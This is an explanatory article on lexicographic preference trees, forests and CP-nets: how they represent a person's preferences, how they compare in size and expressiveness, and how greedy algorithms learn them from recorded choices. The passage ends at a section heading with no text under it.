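# Learning readable models of a person's preferences: lexicographic trees, forests and CP-nets

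## What preference trees and CP-nets say

A preference model is a compact description of which options a person would choose over which others. Many such models give every option a score, but lexicographic preference trees, forests of these trees, and conditional preference networks (CP-nets) use rules about the features of an option instead. A rule can specify which feature to look at first, or which value of a feature the person prefers under certain conditions, such as white wine rather than red with fish. Researchers in artificial intelligence built these models for software that chooses on someone's behalf or helps someone choose, such as recommender systems, product configurators and aids to medical decisions. Much of the later work concerns learning a suitable tree or network from a record of the person's choices.

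A model is needed because there can be too many options for a person to judge one by one. An *attribute* is one feature of an option, such as the price of a car, with a finite set of values. An *option* is one complete combination of values, and the set of all options is a *combinatorial domain*. Its size is the product of the numbers of values, so it grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Even a modest domain of ten attributes with four values each has 4^10 = 1,048,576 options. *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees and Forests over Multi-Valued Attributes* (Liu and Truszczynski, 2016) used this size as the upper limit for the datasets in its experiments. Judging every option at one second each would take about twelve days without a break, and the options form about 550 billion pairs.

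Nobody keeps a ranking like that in their head, and people rarely need one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person choosing among five objects who knows that she likes the first best. She can leave the other four unranked. But software designers don't know in advance which options will be available, so they want a rule that covers any pair of options and is still short enough to write down.

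Such a rule can use numbers. In an additive model, each value of each attribute is worth some points, and the option with the higher total is preferred. A good price can then make up for a disliked colour, and the gap between two totals roughly indicates how strongly the person prefers one option to the other. Trees and CP-nets are *ordinal*, or qualitative, which means they represent the order of preferences but not their strength. The classic argument for using only order comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who argued in 1909 that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons because nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, argue more practically that ordinary users of a shopping site lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to supply a utility function, and may manage little more than ranking a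 few narrowly described outcomes.

### Lexicographic trees

A dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second letter only where the first letters agree. A *lexicographic tree* (LP-tree) orders options the same way: it compares two options on the most important attribute and moves to the next attribute only if they tie. The simplest LP-tree is a *flat list*, which has a fixed order of attributes and a fixed order of values for each. In a tree that branches, which attribute comes second can depend on the value of the first.

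Liu and Truszczynski give the example of a car buyer choosing among 36 possible cars, which vary by body type (minivan, sedan or sport), make (Honda or Ford), price (low, medium or high) and transmission (automatic or manual). In her preference tree, body type matters most, and she prefers minivans to sedans and sedans to sport cars. She compares two minivans by make, preferring Honda to Ford. She compares two sedans by price, preferring medium to low and low to high. She compares two sport cars by transmission, preferring manual to automatic.

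Next, she compares a medium-priced automatic Ford sedan with a high-priced manual Honda sedan. Both are sedans, so body type does not separate them. The next attribute on the sedan branch is price, where she prefers medium to high, so the Ford wins and the comparison ends. Her preferences for Honda among minivans and for manual among sport cars don't matter here, because those rules are on other branches.

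Followed to the end, the four rules sort all 36 cars into seven classes:

| Place | Cars | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honda minivans | 6 |
| 2 | Ford minivans | 6 |
| 3 | Medium-priced sedans | 4 |
| 4 | Low-priced sedans | 4 |
| 5 | High-priced sedans | 4 |
| 6 | Manual sport cars | 6 |
| 7 | Automatic sport cars | 6 |

In the table, cars in the same class tie, so a cheap Honda minivan and an expensive one share first place. The tree doesn't show whether the buyer is indifferent to a minivan's price or whether her preference was just never recorded. An advantage lower in the tree also can't make up for a loss higher up, so the worst sedan ranks above the best sport car, whatever they cost.

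Weights can imitate this behaviour. With three two-valued attributes, weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce a flat list exactly, because the first weight exceeds the other two together. So trees differ from scoring models mainly in how much work a reader must do to find which option is preferred, and less in which orders are possible. With a tree, the reader looks at one attribute at a time, usually stops early, and never adds anything up.

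In Liu and Truszczynski's definition, every non-leaf node has one attribute, a strict order of that attribute's values, and one branch for each value. No attribute appears twice on the same path. Each option therefore follows a single path from the top of the tree to a leaf. The order at the node where two options' paths split determines which option is preferred. If the paths never split, the options tie. *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations* (Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2010) had earlier given a general definition of LP-trees that required every attribute to appear on every branch. Under that definition, the paths of any two different options must split somewhere, so the options cannot tie.

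In Booth and colleagues' example, a computer buyer prefers any laptop to any desktop, whatever their other features. For laptops, colour is the next most important feature, and she prefers yellow to black because she doesn't want to bring a bland machine to meetings. For desktops, the optical drive matters more than colour, and she prefers black to yellow. Her colour preference is a *conditional preference* because it depends on the type of computer. Whether colour matters more than the drive also depends on the type, which is called *conditional importance*. Although she likes black desktops, she prefers a yellow desktop with a DVD writer to a black one with only a reader, because the drive matters more to her than the colour.

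A *forest* is a collection of LP-trees over the same attributes. Each tree compares two options independently, and a voting rule combines the results.

### CP-nets

An LP-tree needs an order of importance, and people often express preferences without having one in mind. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who said while discussing furniture with his wife, "A round table is better than a square one." He meant that a round table beats a square one of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table beats any square one. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* (all else equal) preference.

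A CP-net collects statements of this kind in a graph with tables. For each attribute, the person first names its parents, which are the other attributes that can affect her preference over its values. An arrow runs from each parent to the attribute. A table then gives her order of the attribute's values for every combination of the parents' values. Each row of the table holds all else equal, so it directly compares only *swap pairs*, options that differ in exactly one attribute. An arrow from the dish to the wine means only that the wine she prefers depends on the dish. Diagrams of cause and effect use similar arrows, but *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) notes that the graphs in this literature encode preference rather than causal structure.

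The smallest example in Boutilier and colleagues' paper is a dinner of soup and wine. With fish and meat in place of their two soups, it has these rules:

- Dish: fish over meat.
- Wine: with fish, white over red; with meat, red over white.

There are four possible dinners. The dish rule compares two swap pairs, placing fish-white above meat-white and fish-red above meat-red. The wine rule places fish-white above fish-red and meat-red above meat-white. Together they give

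fish-white > fish-red > meat-red > meat-white.

No other ranking fits both rules, which Boutilier and colleagues find somewhat surprising. The middle link is the move from meat-red to fish-red, which improves the dish but spoils the wine, since red suits meat but not fish. The move is still an improvement because the dish rule holds for any fixed wine. Violating the preference for a parent is therefore worse than violating the preference for its child, even though nobody stated an order of importance. An LP-tree with the dish on top and the same two rules produces the same order.

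Changing one attribute to a value that its table ranks higher is an improving flip, and a chain of such flips is a *flipping sequence*. For example, one sequence starts at meat-white, switches the wine to get meat-red, then the dish to get fish-red, then the wine again to get fish-white. A CP-net *entails* that one option is better than another if the first is better in every ranking that fits all the tables. Checking every ranking is impractical except in very small cases, but it isn't necessary if the arrows form no cycle. Boutilier and colleagues proved that such a network entails a comparison exactly when a flipping sequence leads from the worse option to the better one. When no sequence leads in either direction, the two options are *incomparable*.

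Some dinners become incomparable when the diner's tastes are simpler. Suppose she prefers fish to meat whatever the wine, and white to red whatever the dish. Fish-white is still the best dinner, and meat-red is now the worst. The only improving flip from either fish-red or meat-white leads to fish-white, so no sequence of improving flips leads from one to the other, and the CP-net leaves them incomparable. Each includes one of the two things she prefers, but the tables don't show which matters more to her. An LP-tree with the dish first ranks fish-red higher, while one with the wine first ranks meat-white higher, and both are consistent with every row of the CP-net. The arrow from dish to wine gave the dish priority in the first version of the dinner, but this version has no such arrow, so neither has priority.

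That priority has limits even where there are arrows. Boutilier and colleagues describe another diner, who prefers meat to fish as a main course. She prefers fish soup before a meat main course and vegetable soup before fish, with white wine if the soup is fish and red if it is vegetable. Eight dinners form 28 pairs, and her CP-net decides 27 of them. The undecided pair is meat with vegetable soup and white wine, and fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The first dinner goes against her preferences for soup and wine, while the second goes against only her preference for the main course, which ranks above both. The CP-net does not determine whether going against two lower-ranked preferences is worse than going against one higher-ranked preference. An LP-tree with the main course on top always ranks the meat dinner higher.

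### "All else equal" and "whatever the rest"

In *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, Fargier and Mengin (2021) express CP-nets and LP-trees in one language, so the difference between them can be stated exactly. Each statement in this language has a condition, a preference between values, and a list of attributes that may vary freely. In a CP-net the list is empty, so the preference holds when all else is equal. In an LP-tree the list contains every less important attribute, so the preference holds whatever values those attributes take.

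A preference statement decides far more pairs of options when read as part of an LP-tree than when read as "all else equal". In the domain of ten attributes with four values each, a single statement that one value of the top attribute is better than another decides 4^9 = 262,144 pairs under the all-else-equal reading and about 69 billion under the LP-tree reading. An LP-tree can therefore also be wrong about far more of the person's preferences.

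Real preferences may well mix the two. Fargier and Mengin imagine someone planning a holiday who would rather go now than next month, whatever the destination and transport, which is an LP-tree kind of statement. She also ranks three cities, all else equal, with city 3 first and city 1 second, and if she goes now she prefers flying to driving. So flying to city 3 beats driving to city 1, but these statements leave open whether flying to city 1 beats driving to city 3, just like fish-red against meat-white. She would rather fly to city 1, and to record this she has to add a statement about city and transport together. A plain CP-net cannot include such a statement, since its tables cover one attribute at a time.

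Incomparability is easy to confuse with a tie, which means that the person likes two options equally. Incomparable options have no ranking, not even as equals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry lists several possible causes. The person may not have thought the matter through yet, there may be several equally legitimate ways for her to settle it, or the considerations may not fit on one scale, as when someone has to say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A CP-net represents all of these cases the same way, by leaving the pair unranked. An LP-tree can represent ties but not incomparability. If it ranks a pair on which the person has no view, the ranking comes from the order of importance, not from anything she expressed.

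Ties cause trouble in CP-nets too. Suppose a diner likes fish and meat equally and only wants the wine to match. If her rules are read as comparisons with all else equal, fish-white is better than fish-red, fish-red is equal to meat-red, meat-red is better than meat-white, and meat-white is equal to fish-white. Fish-white would then have to be better than itself, so no ranking fits. Boutilier and colleagues attribute the problem to the arrow from dish to wine, which makes the wine subsidiary to the dish, although the diner didn't mean that. They suggest treating dish and wine as one combined attribute or using a network with a cycle. Cycles are risky because some cyclic networks fit no ranking, whereas every network without a cycle fits at least one if its tables contain no ties.

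### Origins, and what "readable" means

The two families have separate origins. Economists and decision theorists knew lexicographic orders long before anyone wrote programs to learn them, and Fishburn (1974) surveyed the field in *Lexicographic Orders, Utilities and Decision Rules*. Consumer researchers used them to describe how people shop. Jedidi and Kohli (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, found that two-thirds of their subjects used some lexicographic rule when judging personal computers, though only one in five used the standard one. All-else-equal preference comes from philosophical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the logical study of preference to books by Sören Halldén (1957) and Georg Henrik von Wright (1963). Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences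 as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, worked on such comparisons for planning programs, and Boutilier and colleagues then added the graph, which keeps the collection of statements compact.

People who work on these models often call them readable, intuitive or explainable. A model can usefully be called readable if a person can follow its rule by hand and predict how it ranks options she has not seen before. A model can meet this standard whether or not the person whose choices it was learned from decides in that way. A small LP-tree meets it very well, because the reader follows one branch until she reaches an attribute on which the options differ. A large tree is harder to read as a whole, since in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the number of attributes, but a single comparison still uses only one path.

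CP-nets are readable in a more limited sense. Each row of a table is a sentence that anyone can check against her own taste. The best option is also easy to find: the reader starts with the attributes that have no parents, gives each its preferred value, and works down the arrows. In the first dinner example, this gives fish, then white wine. Comparing two arbitrary options is harder, because the reader has to find a flipping sequence or establish that none exists, and the sequence can be indirect. In another of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, about evening dress, the wearer prefers a black jacket and black trousers, and wants a red shirt if the two match and a white one if they don't. One of the sequences from an all-white suit to an all-black one, with a red shirt at both ends, changes the shirt to white and back again. This is manageable with three attributes, but Fargier and Mengin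 report that, in general, comparing options is computationally intractable for many models built from such statements. A reader faced with a dozen attributes may therefore understand every row and still be unable to predict how two options compare.

Claims that people find these models easy to follow deserve some caution. Allen, Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models*, describe LP-trees, forests and CP-nets as intuitive and explainable, citing earlier work. They built a prototype that draws the learned trees for the user and takes her corrections, but left a study of it with human subjects for future work.

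## Choosing a kind of model and the choices to record

Anyone who wants to learn a person's preferences has to decide which kind of model to fit and which of the person's choices to record before running a learning program. These decisions depend on each other. A richer model can represent more kinds of taste but needs more data, and some kinds of data contain no information about what a model is meant to capture.

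### Four kinds of tree

An LP-tree's order of importance can be fixed or conditional, and so can its order of each attribute's values. Booth and colleagues worked out how much information each combination requires when every attribute has two values. For ten attributes, which make 1,024 options, their formulas give these figures:

| Order of importance | Order of values | Questions needed in the worst case | VC dimension |
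|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed (flat list) | about 32 | 10 |
| Conditional | Fixed | about 757 | not given |
| Fixed | Conditional | about 1,045 | 1,023 |
| Conditional | Conditional | about 1,770 | 1,023 |

The third column assumes an interview in which a program shows the person two options at a time and she says which she prefers. Each answer can at best halve the number of models that fit her answers, so the program needs at least as many questions as the base-2 logarithm of the number of models. With *n* attributes there are *n*! orders of importance and 2^*n* ways to pick the better value of each attribute. A flat list therefore takes at least *n* + log₂(*n*!) questions.

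A well-designed interview comes close to this minimum. Suppose there are four attributes and the interview has already established the better value of each. The program offers one option with the better values of only the first two attributes, and another with the better values of only the last two. The option she picks has the better value of her most important attribute, and one more question of the same kind identifies that attribute. If importance is conditional, the program has to repeat this search on every branch, and the number of branches doubles at each level.

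Sorting all 1,024 options without a model would take about 8,770 questions. A flat list reduces that number by a factor of about 275, but the most general trees reduce it by a factor of only five. If the designer can safely assume which value of each attribute is better, such as a lower price, a flat list over ten attributes takes only about 22 questions.

The last column matters when the choices already exist and nobody can collect more. The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures how easily a class of models can fit meaningless answers. It is the size of the largest set of pairs for which some model in the class matches each possible pattern of answers. For flat lists it equals the number of attributes, *n*. For trees with conditional preferences it is 2^*n* − 1, and no class of models that rank options consistently can exceed that. This is because any 2^*n* pairs drawn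 from 2^*n* options contain a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A, and no ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

Trees with conditional preferences are therefore as flexible as a ranking can be. Such a tree could perfectly fit some sets of a thousand comparisons even if the person had answered at random. Booth and colleagues call this result "rather negative", but add that ordinary decision trees have a VC dimension of the same order and still work well in practice.

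### How many trees, how many networks

A count of the possible models gives another view of the same problem. Thomas Allen's tutorial slides on learning CP-nets (2016) list the number of CP-nets for small numbers of two-valued attributes, and Booth and colleagues' formulas give the corresponding numbers of trees:

| Attributes | Flat lists | All LP-trees | CP-nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 |
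| 3 | 48 | 1,536 | 488 |
| 4 | 384 | 18.9 million | 481,776 |
| 5 | 3,840 | 3.6 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^11 |

Choosing a tree instead of a CP-net does not by itself make the learning problem smaller. There are fewer flat lists, the simplest trees, than CP-nets. With three attributes there are ten times as many CP-nets as flat lists, and with four there are over a thousand times as many. But when importance and preferences can both be conditional, there are more trees than CP-nets at every size in the table.

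### What it costs to compare two options

Trees have a clearer advantage after learning. In an LP-tree over ten attributes, a comparison takes at most ten steps. Deciding whether a CP-net has a flipping sequence between two options, a problem called *dominance testing*, can take far longer. For CP-nets in general, including those with cycles, it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. The complete problems are the hardest of these, and nobody knows a method for them that stays fast as problems grow.

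Dominance testing becomes easy if the designer restricts the network. In *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search*, Allen, Siler and Goldsmith (2017) work with networks in which every attribute has two values and at most one parent. The time to compare two options in such a network grows linearly with the number of attributes. But the restriction excludes most networks. Their encoding implies that only 2,000 of the 481,776 networks over four attributes in the table meet it. None of these can represent a diner whose choice of wine depends on both the dish and the sauce.

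A CP-net may answer quickly but still leave two options incomparable. Without arrows, it ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good on every attribute. With ten two-valued attributes, it ranks about 11% of the pairs, whereas a complete LP-tree ranks all of them. Adding arrows increases this share by an amount that depends on the network.

The choice of model depends on what the software has to do. A product configurator that only needs the best combination can get it directly from an acyclic CP-net, but an LP-tree is much easier to use in a program that must rank the items in stock. Fargier and Mengin discuss a compromise in which a program translates a model in advance into a form that can be queried quickly, even if that form takes up much more space.

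### The trade-off objection

An LP-tree is fast because it ignores every attribute below the one that decides, which is also the main objection to it. Suppose a shopper puts price first and is comparing a £599 laptop with a £600 one that has twice the battery life. A flat list with exact prices ranks the £599 laptop higher, and would do so even if the £600 one were better in every other respect, although hardly anyone shops that way.

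The objection is weaker when the top attribute has only a few, very different values. *Multi-angle view on preference elicitation for negotiation support systems* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2008) describes a list that puts location first, then accommodation, then type of holiday. The list ranks an active holiday in a Mediterranean hotel above a relaxing one in an Alpine apartment, even though the first is worse on both other attributes. Someone set on the Mediterranean might well agree with that ranking.

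Designers can also group prices into bands. If the bands are £500–599 and £600–699, laptops at £500 and £599 tie on price and are ranked by battery life. A small price difference then overrides battery life only when it crosses the edge of a band, so a £599 laptop still beats a £600 one however long their batteries last.

The psychologist Amos Tversky described a rule without such edges in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). In his *lexicographic semiorder*, the first attribute decides only if the difference between the options exceeds a threshold, and otherwise the next attribute decides. Say the shopper ignores price differences of up to £50 and then prefers the longer battery life:

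| Laptop | Price | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| A | £600 | 8 hours |
| B | £640 | 10 hours |
| C | £680 | 12 hours |

She prefers B to A, since they are only £40 apart and B lasts longer. For the same reason she prefers C to B. But C costs £80 more than A, so she goes by price and prefers A to C. Her choices are *intransitive*. They go in a circle, so there is no best laptop for a program to recommend. No LP-tree can reproduce them, and neither can any model that gives each laptop a score.

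A model can allow such circles. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic, 2022) modifies a standard statistical method by dropping its assumption that every item has a hidden score, so the predicted choices can be intransitive. This may predict an inconsistent person's choices better, but it doesn't produce a rule she could follow by hand.

A more modest repair is to keep the tree but let one node hold several attributes, with a single order over their combined values, as Fargier and Mengin's definition allows. A node for price and battery life, with four bands each, would rank 16 combinations, and could place a slightly more expensive laptop with a much better battery above a cheaper one with a worse battery. The person can then trade one attribute off against the other, and her preferences remain transitive. But the table grows quickly with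 each added attribute, so this works for only one or two important trade-offs.

### Points and decision trees

If trade-offs are common, an additive model is the obvious alternative to a flat list. With suitable weights, it can reproduce every flat list and many other orders. By a standard result on linear classifiers, its VC dimension over *n* two-valued attributes is *n*, the same as a flat list's, so by that measure it needs no more data. The reason to choose a flat list is therefore that it is easier to read, or that the person really decides that way.

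A program can estimate the weights of an additive model from comparisons, without asking people for numbers. Critics often object that people can't supply those numbers, which is a fair complaint about questionnaires. Leenders and colleagues (2025), in *DT-PBO*, ask why someone should rate a slice of cake 7 and not 8. Conditional preferences are a more serious difficulty. If a diner wants white wine with fish and red with meat, no fixed number of points for each wine will work, because white has to beat red with fish and lose to it with meat. The designer can add points for particular combinations of dish and wine, but with many such terms the model is no longer easy to read.

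Ordinary decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, can represent conditions more naturally. The simplest approach is to treat each pair of options as one case and have the tree predict the winner. Leenders and colleagues note that this tree may pick a different winner when the two options swap places. Entering every comparison in both orders addresses this, but it doubles the data and makes the tree learn two rules for one preference. Other researchers train the tree on the differences between the two options. This loses the actual values, so a £50 gap between cheap laptops looks the same as a £50 gap between expensive ones. With either method, a reader can follow individual predictions but cannot easily see which option is best overall.

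Leenders and colleagues propose a method that sorts the options themselves into groups. For each possible split, such as "under £650", the program counts the comparisons in which the winner is on one side and the loser on the other. It subtracts those that go the opposite way and divides by the total number of comparisons. Suppose there are ten comparisons between laptops. If the cheaper laptop won six across the split, the more expensive one won one, and the other three pairs were on the same side, the split scores (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. The program takes the split with the highest score, ignoring the sign, and repeats this on each side. It then estimates a value for each final group of options and how uncertain that value is.

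Below a split, the program sets aside every pair that the split has separated. An LP-tree is similar, since its lower nodes don't affect a pair that a higher node has decided. The difference is that Leenders and colleagues bring the separated pairs back at the end to estimate the values of the groups. A group of expensive laptops with long battery life can therefore rank above a group of cheap ones with short battery life, even if price was the first split. The tree is still read from the top down, but its first attribute doesn't override everything else.

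Leenders and colleagues designed the method to find a person's favourite option in few questions. Across eight benchmark functions, it was competitive with the usual Gaussian-process models, most forms of which they consider black boxes, and it ran much faster. These tests measure the speed of the search, so they don't show whether the tree would predict a person's other choices better than an LP-tree would.

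Reliable splits also need a fair amount of data. Leenders and colleagues give a bound on the error in the scores, which they treat only as a rough justification. By this bound, with 20 candidate splits, it takes about 335 comparisons to be 95% sure that no score is off by 0.2 or more. Each split passes on only some of the comparisons, so the lower parts of the tree are learned from far fewer.

### What different records reveal

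The most informative choices to record depend on the model. Swap pairs suit CP-nets because each answer fills in part of one table, but they don't show which attributes matter more to the person. To learn an LP-tree, a program also needs pairs that require a trade-off between attributes, such as fish with red wine against meat with white.

Records of everyday choices mostly contain arbitrary pairs. With ten two-valued attributes, only about 1% of all pairs are swap pairs, which differ in exactly one attribute, so a program that needs them will usually have to ask for them. Arbitrary pairs are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If the person decides lexicographically and the winner is better on three attributes and worse on two, then one of the three outranks each of the other two, but the comparison doesn't show which one.

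Records often show only what the person selected. *Object Ranking* (Kamishima, 2009) gives the example of a user who reads down a list of search results and picks the third. We can reasonably infer that she preferred it to the first two, which she presumably saw, but not how she would compare it with the fourth and fifth. A shop can infer even less if it records sales but not what else was on the shelf.

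Learning from selections also requires assuming that a preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. In Kamishima's example, someone who prefers an apple to an orange should do so whether or not there is also a banana. LP-trees, CP-nets and additive models all build in this assumption, so none of them can represent a third option changing how the person sees the other two.

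Rankings are efficient, since one ranking of ten items gives 45 pairwise comparisons. But people can't sort hundreds of items, so the researcher has to give them small groups. A ranking also doesn't show whether the person likes anything on the list. Ratings do, but each person uses the scale differently, and its design affects the answers. Kamishima cites findings that people give more positive scores when the scale has no neutral point, and that seeing a predicted score influences their own scores. In his own work, replacing scores with rankings improved predictions even after he adjusted for differences in how people use the scale.

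The most direct approach is to ask the person to state the model. Boutilier and colleagues originally expected people to supply CP-nets this way. Allen's slides describe an experiment in which participants made choices and then had to draw "a map of how you made your decisions" as a network with tables. He lists introspection among the limitations of existing methods. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith explain this doubt by citing psychological research in which people's reported preferences often disagreed with their choices, and thinking about their reasons often left people less satisfied with what they chose.

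### How consistent people are

Choices are unreliable too. Allen and colleagues cite a survey by Kamishima and Akaho in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi and then, minutes later, gave each a score. In 68% of cases the order implied by the scores disagreed with the ranking. If a case means one person's whole list, a single reversed pair out of 45 is enough to count as a disagreement, and independent errors in about 2.5% of pairs would produce the same 68%. The survey would then show that most people are not perfectly consistent over a whole list, but it would not show that most of their comparisons are unreliable.

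The cause of an inconsistency matters as much as its frequency. Allen and colleagues mention users who click on the wrong item, want variety, or choose a meal that a guest will also enjoy, and users whose tastes have changed since their choices were recorded. More data will dilute the wrong clicks, but it won't help with choices made for a guest, because those are consistent with a taste that isn't the user's own, and a program may learn that taste accurately.

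Pommeranz and colleagues compared several ways of collecting preferences from the same people. Their 32 participants, mostly students and researchers in information technology, considered 27 holidays, covering every combination of three locations, three types of accommodation and three types of holiday. Each participant ranked all 27 on cards. In other tasks they ranked or rated the individual values, rated whole holidays, expressed their feelings by adjusting a cartoon face, or moved from one holiday to another by changing one attribute at a time. Pommeranz and colleagues then used a program to turn the answers about individual values into lexicographic rankings of the 27 holidays, and compared these with each participant's own ranking.

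Participants found ranking all 27 cards the most laborious task and liked it least. Ordering the values of each attribute, and then the attributes by importance, took little effort and produced some of the closest matches to participants' own rankings. The cartoon face produced worse matches. Every generated ranking was clearly closer to the participant's own than a random one would be. Pommeranz and colleagues present this comparison as a first test with users of the claim that lexicographic orders reflect real preferences.

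It is a weak test of that claim because a random ranking is easy to beat. If a participant really did decide lexicographically, and the program had the right order of values but exactly the reverse order of importance, its ranking would still have a correlation of 0.23 with the participant's (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Also, all the rankings in this comparison came from the lexicographic rule, so the results show which way of asking worked best with that rule, not whether an additive model would have done better.

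When participants in the study searched for their favourite holiday by changing one attribute at a time, 26 of the 32 reached the holiday they had ranked first with the cards. Only 14 reached the same least favourite by both methods. People seem much surer about the top of their list than the bottom, which is somewhat reassuring for a designer who mainly wants to recommend a good holiday. The order in which participants changed attributes was not significantly related to the order of importance they stated, so a program could not have inferred the stated order from the search.

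For 11 participants, the favourite and least favourite holidays had at least one value in common. One liked a relaxing holiday in an Alpine apartment best and a city trip to an Alpine campsite least. Pommeranz and colleagues conclude that about a third of participants had preferences that depended on other attributes, which would rule out a flat list for them. But a participant who simply didn't care about location could give the same answers, especially as the search for the worst holiday started from the best one and she had no reason to change the location. Some of the overlap may also be noise, given how unstable the least favourites were. Two more questions would help to distinguish these explanations: would she rather go to the Alps or the Mediterranean to relax, and which would she choose for a city trip? If her answer changes, she needs a model with conditional preferences. If she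 has no preference either time, a flat list that leaves out location will do.

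## Learning a lexicographic tree from comparisons

Once the designer has picked a kind of tree and collected some comparisons, a program searches for a tree of that kind that agrees with as many comparisons as possible. Usually no tree agrees with all of them. Most programs build the tree from the top down using a *greedy* method, meaning they never go back to change an earlier step.

### Building the tree from the top

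For a flat list, the greedy algorithm that Liu and Truszczynski use repeats three steps:

1. For each unused attribute, find the order of its values that gets the most comparisons right, and count them.
2. Put the attribute with the highest count next in the list, with that order of values.
3. Discard every comparison in which the two options differ on that attribute, whether the list got it right or wrong.

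It stops when no comparisons remain. Wrongly decided comparisons go too, because nothing lower in the list can change the result.

Suppose a car buyer has made these nine choices:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheap automatic minivan | cheap automatic sedan |
| 2 | expensive manual minivan | cheap manual sedan |
| 3 | expensive automatic minivan | expensive automatic sedan |
| 4 | expensive manual minivan | expensive automatic sedan |
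| 5 | cheap automatic minivan | expensive automatic minivan |
| 6 | cheap manual minivan | expensive manual minivan |
| 7 | cheap manual minivan | expensive automatic minivan |
| 8 | expensive automatic sedan | cheap automatic sedan |
| 9 | expensive automatic sedan | cheap manual sedan |

The body types differ in choices 1 to 4, and she took the minivan every time, so body type scores four. The prices differ in six choices. She took the cheaper car in three of them, so price scores three whether the program ranks the cheaper or the more expensive car higher. Transmission differs in three choices and scores two, with manual ranked above automatic. Body type has the highest score, so the program puts it first and discards choices 1 to 4.

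Of the remaining five choices, ranking low prices above high ones gets 5, 6 and 7 right and the other two wrong. Transmission can get only one right. Price therefore goes second, and because it decides all five choices, the list ends there. The finished list ranks minivans above sedans, then low prices above high ones, and gets seven of the nine choices right. Transmission isn't in the list, so two cars that differ only in transmission tie.

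No flat list does better. Choices 5 and 8 are swap pairs on price that the buyer decided in opposite ways, so every flat list misses at least one of them. Choices 7 and 9 each compare a cheap manual car with an expensive automatic one of the same body type. A flat list has to treat these two choices alike, but the buyer took the cheap manual minivan and the expensive automatic sedan, so the list misses one of these too.

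A conditional tree can do better because this buyer seems to want a cheap minivan or an expensive sedan. After placing body type, the program sends the three undecided comparisons about minivans down one branch and the two about sedans down the other, then repeats its steps on each branch. It picks price on both, ranking low over high for minivans and high over low for sedans, and gets all five comparisons right. The tree now gets all nine comparisons right with three nodes, one more node than the flat list. Price comes second on both branches, so only the order of its values needs to be conditional.

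In the remaining kind of tree, the order of attributes can vary between branches, but each attribute has the same order of values everywhere. The result depends on which branch the program fills in first. If it starts with the minivans, it ranks low prices above high for the whole tree. That order would get both comparisons on the sedan branch wrong, so the program uses transmission there, gets choice 9 right and choice 8 wrong, and finishes with eight out of nine. If it starts with the sedans, it ranks high prices above low, gets choices 5 and 6 wrong, and finishes with seven. Liu and Truszczynski ran two versions for this kind of tree, one that completes each branch before starting the next and one that fills in the tree level by level.

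### Which attribute counts as best

Step 1 counts only the comparisons that an attribute gets right, so the program can make avoidable mistakes. Suppose the record contained only choices 5, 6 and 7, plus two in which an expensive minivan beat a cheap sedan with the same transmission. Price gets three right and two wrong, while body type gets two right and none wrong. The program puts price first, and no later attribute can correct the two mistakes. A list with body type first and price second would have got all five right.

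Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, analyse a greedy method that instead picks the attribute with the fewest mistakes at each step. They assume that the better value of each attribute is already known, so the program has to learn only the order of importance. They prove that the method finds a list without mistakes whenever one exists. Otherwise, its list makes at most *n* times as many mistakes as the best list, where *n* is the number of attributes. The first attribute of the best list can't make more mistakes than the whole list does, so the attribute with the fewest mistakes can't either. The same holds for the remaining comparisons at each later step, and adding up the mistakes over *n* steps gives the bound.

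A factor of *n* is a weak guarantee, and Schmitt and Martignon show that it can't be improved by much. For ten attributes, they construct ten comparisons of which the best list gets eight right and the greedy list gets none. One attribute decides all ten comparisons, eight of them correctly. Eight other attributes each decide a single comparison and get it wrong. Because each of these makes only one mistake, while the good attribute makes two, the greedy program uses them first, and they wrongly decide all eight comparisons that the good attribute would have got right. With Liu and Truszczynski's count, the program would have picked the good attribute first. The failure also depends on the fixed value orders, since a program that could reverse them would get all ten right.

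In *Learning Conditional Lexicographic Preference Trees*, Bräuning and Hüllermeier score an attribute by the number of comparisons it gets right minus the number it gets wrong, divided by the number it decides. Ties go to the attribute that decides more comparisons. On the nine car choices, this builds the same conditional tree as before. Among the minivans, price and transmission both score 1, but price decides three comparisons and transmission only one, so price is chosen. The weakness of this score is that it favours attributes with little evidence. An attribute that decides only one comparison and gets it right scores 1, while one that gets 95 out of 100 right scores 0.9.

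Booth and colleagues use the strictest rule, which admits an attribute only if it contradicts none of the remaining comparisons. This works if the person's choices fit a tree perfectly, but a single wrong click can make it fail. If the car buyer had once clicked on a cheap automatic sedan instead of a minivan, every attribute would contradict at least one comparison, and the program would return no tree. They acknowledge that their algorithm is "quite error-sensitive". Counting or averaging avoids this failure, since body type would still get four choices right and one wrong.

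### Why the best tree is hard to find

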